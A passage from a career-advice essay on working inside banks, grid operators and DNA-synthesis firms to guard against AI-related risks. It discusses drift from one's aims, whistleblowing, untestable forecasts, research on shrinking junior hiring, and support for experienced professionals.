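At a steady rate, that would mean losing about 13 per cent of those who remained each year, with only a quarter left after ten years. The real rate probably falls over time, because the least committed leave first. Savoie also relied on his own judgement of people he knew. He didn't compare people in ordinary companies with those at charities, so we can't tell from his count whether working in industry makes dropping out more likely.

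Even a much lower rate would matter to someone who needs ten years to gain influence. If she had a 5 per cent chance each year of losing her aim, she would have about a 60 per cent chance of still holding it by the time she could act on it. The risk is smaller for an established insider, because she can start this year.

Some of these changes of mind are correct. A banker may learn that the failure she feared is nearly impossible and sensibly stop working on it. People in direct work can lose their commitment too, and colleagues who share the same beliefs may be slow to notice a mistake. But nobody at an insider's workplace would ask why she had stopped.

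Someone on this path could go through her plans twice a year with a friend who has similar aims, using a page she wrote before she started. Living on much less than she earns would also make it easier to leave. These precautions have little downside, though there is not much evidence on how well they work.

### Why warnings stay private

An insider learns about dangers partly because her employer trusts her with confidential information. Her contract will usually forbid her from sharing it, and colleagues may treat a warning to outsiders as betrayal.

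In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees revealed about 17 per cent of the cases, a larger share than auditors or the main financial regulator. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee was named, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or having their duties changed significantly as a result.

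Richard Bowen had a similar experience at Citigroup, though he hadn't gone to a journalist. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that after he warned his managers about bad mortgages, he went from supervising 220 people to two.

Rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money the government recovers. This is especially relevant in health care because the government pays for so much of it. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. Other differences between the industries could explain some of that gap.

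A longtermist would often be in a weaker position than these employees, because many of the things she worries about are legal, unlike fraud. A bank, for example, may be free to let its staff forget how to lend without AI. Laws that protect whistleblowers mostly cover reports of lawbreaking or of particular dangers, and there is no money to recover from a disaster that hasn't happened. The study covers only frauds that became public, so it can't show how many employees knew something and said nothing.

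For most insiders, the solution is a job that includes giving warnings. A safety officer whose job is to send incident reports to an industry body doesn't break a promise by sending them. Before accepting an offer, a candidate can ask a lawyer what the contract would stop her from telling a regulator. Enough savings to live on for a year would make a threat of dismissal less frightening.

Secrecy is sometimes right, too. Microsoft's team delayed publishing the flaw in DNA screening until suppliers could fix it. An employee who leaked it earlier would have helped attackers. An insider who finds a similar flaw needs a confidential way to reach the people who can fix it, including those at other companies.

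### When the expected problem never comes

Suppose a banker expects AI agents to cause sudden runs on several banks at once. She spends eight years building emergency limits on withdrawals, and no such runs occur. Her limits may have prevented them, other banks' precautions may have, or the danger may never have been real. She can't easily tell which, and she has a reason to prefer the first.

The usual defence is that preparation, like insurance, can be worthwhile even if the disaster never comes. This is sound reasoning, but people could use it to excuse any failed prediction.

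Someone on this path can test her argument by making a dated forecast. She might write that by the end of 2029, at least three of her country's ten largest banks will let AI agents move customers' money without human approval. If none does, she should expect the problem she predicted to come later or not at all. If all ten do and nothing goes wrong for several years, she should ask which part of her argument was mistaken.

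Someone on this path can also prepare in ways that help against more than one danger. Cryptographers designed encryption to withstand quantum computers, and it turned out to be a defence against AI's discoveries too. Bank staff who can run payments by hand are useful after a cyberattack, a software fault or a flood. Experience testing systems and responding to emergencies is also useful in other jobs. A very specific plan, such as a limit designed for one company's AI agent, is more likely to be worthless.

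### Fewer junior jobs

People usually enter an industry through a junior job, and American evidence suggests that these jobs are becoming harder to get in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, and divided occupations into five groups ranked by exposure.

From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 in November 2022). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent.

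Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent. Companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs but were not dismissing them more often, so anyone who already had a job was fairly safe.

One possible explanation is that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from practice, and new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge. In the ADP data, employment grew more slowly for young workers in jobs that depend heavily on formal knowledge, and faster for older workers in jobs that depend on experience. Young people's employment also fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. If this explanation is right, AI is reducing the number of junior jobs while making an established insider's experience more valuable.

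Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. They found that interest rates, remote work and a slump in technology hiring did not account for it in their data, but education is harder to rule out. Young people's employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, and the gap fell to 9 points when they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something else may have been hurting graduates, such as lost schooling in the pandemic, or AI may have been affecting graduates in particular, in which case the adjustment hides part of its effect.

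The timing is also imperfect, because exposed occupations began to lose ground in mid-2020, long before ChatGPT, after doing unusually well early in the pandemic. Young people's employment in them fell by about 30 points relative to the least exposed jobs. About 13 of those points only reversed the earlier boom, but the other 17 came later and are harder to dismiss.

The size of the gap also depends on the data. For 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 points in a large government survey. The survey estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. ADP's sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country.

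Evidence from Europe is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer workers were leaving their jobs too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report also found that AI was mainly affecting hiring and entry, and was displacing few existing workers. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, says researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in Britain.

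*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment in Canada generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not a job was exposed to AI. Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether recent changes came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population shifts or trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*).

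Young Canadians are nonetheless having trouble finding work. In mid-2026, more than 20 per cent of those aged 15 to 19 who wanted a job had none, according to CSLS's *Weak Hiring, Not Layoffs, Behind Canada’s Youth Unemployment Surge* (2026). The weakness was concentrated among teenagers, who seldom do the office work that AI is best at. A slump in youth hiring can therefore look like the American one but have mostly other causes.

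Getting into banking or law has probably become harder, whatever the cause, at least in the United States and France. A student should worry more if the cause is AI, because hiring would recover after an ordinary slump but might not after automation. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid long training periods and routine office jobs, and to favour small or growing organisations. It also expects some human jobs to last because the law requires a responsible person, or because customers want an expert to check the machine's work. But many of those jobs go to people with experience, and a shortage of junior jobs would prevent a student from getting it.

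The shortage could help those who do get in. If banks train few lending officers in the 2020s, someone who learned the work in those years may be one of the few people in 2035 who can judge an AI system's decisions. But by then her bank might have stopped asking people to do that.

### Whom the path suits

Most of these failures are less likely for people who are already established in a key industry. They don't need to take a junior job or be patient for ten years, and they have seen how their employer treats people who bring bad news. They also know which problems are real, although they may be so used to some of them that they no longer notice.

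Personal fit matters more here than in a job where the employer shares the person's aims, because an insider gains influence by being good at work that mostly has nothing to do with the distant future. Somebody who finds power engineering dull will probably not rise far enough in it to change anything. Colleagues can usually tell a newcomer within a year or so whether she is doing well, so she can test her fit in a fairly short time.

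People on this path must also be able to work for years without like-minded colleagues. Nobody will give them a list of useful projects or praise them for preventing a disaster that no one else expected. Before changing jobs, they can test themselves by spending their evenings for three months on a safety problem in their present industry. If they give up once nobody is asking about it, they would probably do better in an organisation whose staff share their aims.

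Three imaginary people show how much the advice depends on a person's starting point. The first roles, signs and conditions in the table are suggestions for each person to adjust before she takes a job and has a reason to defend it.

| | Engineering student | Bank risk manager with 15 years' experience | Biotech engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First role | Trainee at a grid operator, close to the control room | Head of testing for AI agents at her present bank | Screening specialist at a DNA supplier or a maker of benchtop DNA printers |
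| Sign of progress after one year | Senior engineers let her run a test alone, and she can explain how a real blackout spread | She has delayed or changed at least one launch, and the bank has a full list of its agents | She has run a realistic test of the screening and got a fault repaired |
| Sign of progress after three years | The company has changed a procedure because of her work and rehearses it | Lending staff regularly practise without AI, and another bank has copied her rules | Other suppliers use her test, or a government standard includes it |
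| Condition for leaving | She has no influence after three years and no likely route to it, or AI does the work she was meant to learn from | Managers twice overrule her on a grave risk without answering her reasons | The company hides a failed test or won't pay for repairs |

The student has the weakest case for this path, because she would still be learning if AI transformed the industry soon. Since nobody depends on her yet, she can apply for direct work at the same time and compare offers. If she does choose an industry, a grid operator looks better than a bank's graduate scheme, because much of the work involves physical equipment and one changed procedure can protect a whole region. A good reputation among the engineers would not count as the three-year sign, because she could earn one without changing anything.

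The risk manager has authority now, and American regulators have left banks to work out their own controls for AI agents, so she could make a difference within months. But her case depends on the uncertain claim that a gradual loss of human control over lending would do lasting harm. Of the people in the table, she is also the one an AI safety organisation would most like as a manager, so she should find out what it would offer before she commits to the bank. If she stays, the main danger is that her approval makes unsafe launches easier, so her one-year sign is a launch that she delayed or changed.

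The biotech engineer has the best case of the three. Gene synthesis did well on the tests for a key industry, and the new American rules will create work for people who understand screening, though they may also make her easier to replace. Once the law requires good screening and plenty of people can provide it, she could do more good by working on the gaps, such as dangerous proteins that resemble nothing in nature, or buyers the rules don't cover. She should therefore be willing to leave her job even if her work there succeeds, not only if it fails.

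All three might also leave if a much better job in direct work becomes available. The years they have already spent in the industry are not a reason to refuse it.

### Support for experienced professionals

Most support for experienced people is meant to help them move into direct work. Dom Jackman founded Escape the City, a careers service for people who want to leave corporate jobs. He says that Successif and High Impact Professionals offer one-to-one coaching, but that it doesn't reach many of the professionals who might use it. His service has had more than 500,000 users, many with 8 to 15 years' experience of running teams and budgets, and he says they rarely hear that organisations working on AI policy or biosecurity need such skills. In 2026 he proposed software to match people's CVs to jobs at such organisations, and asked whether employers would use it.

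Contacts matter a great deal to anyone who may want to switch later. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, the forum writer gergo (2025) guesses that organisations fill 30 to 50 per cent of paid jobs in and around AI safety without an ordinary open competition. They may ask people they know for names, or hire someone who has done a small contract for them. Conor Barnes, replying to the essay, puts the share at more than 80 per cent for senior posts and about 20 per cent for junior ones. Both estimates are impressions, but they suggest that a risk manager who only answers advertisements will miss most of the jobs suited to her.

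She can meet employers at effective altruism conferences, where gergo estimates that about half of the people and sessions focus on AI safety. Programmes such as Successif's have few places, so he also suggests that experienced newcomers team up with younger people who know the field but couldn't raise money for an ambitious project alone. Agile for Good introduces younger people in effective altruism to experienced consultants. One reader of the essay had often met prejudice against older people in the field, while another, who had just turned 50, had not.

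People who intend to stay in their industry have less to choose from. Another of gergo's readers describes what may be the most useful model for them. This reader introduces lobbyists with 20 to 40 years' experience to organisations that need help with a particular policy. The lobbyists work on a short project and then return to their other clients. A biotech engineer could similarly spend a few weeks a year testing screening software for a non-profit, if her employer allowed it. She would meet people who share her aims and could notice if she lost sight of those aims, and she would know whom to call if she decided to leave the industry.
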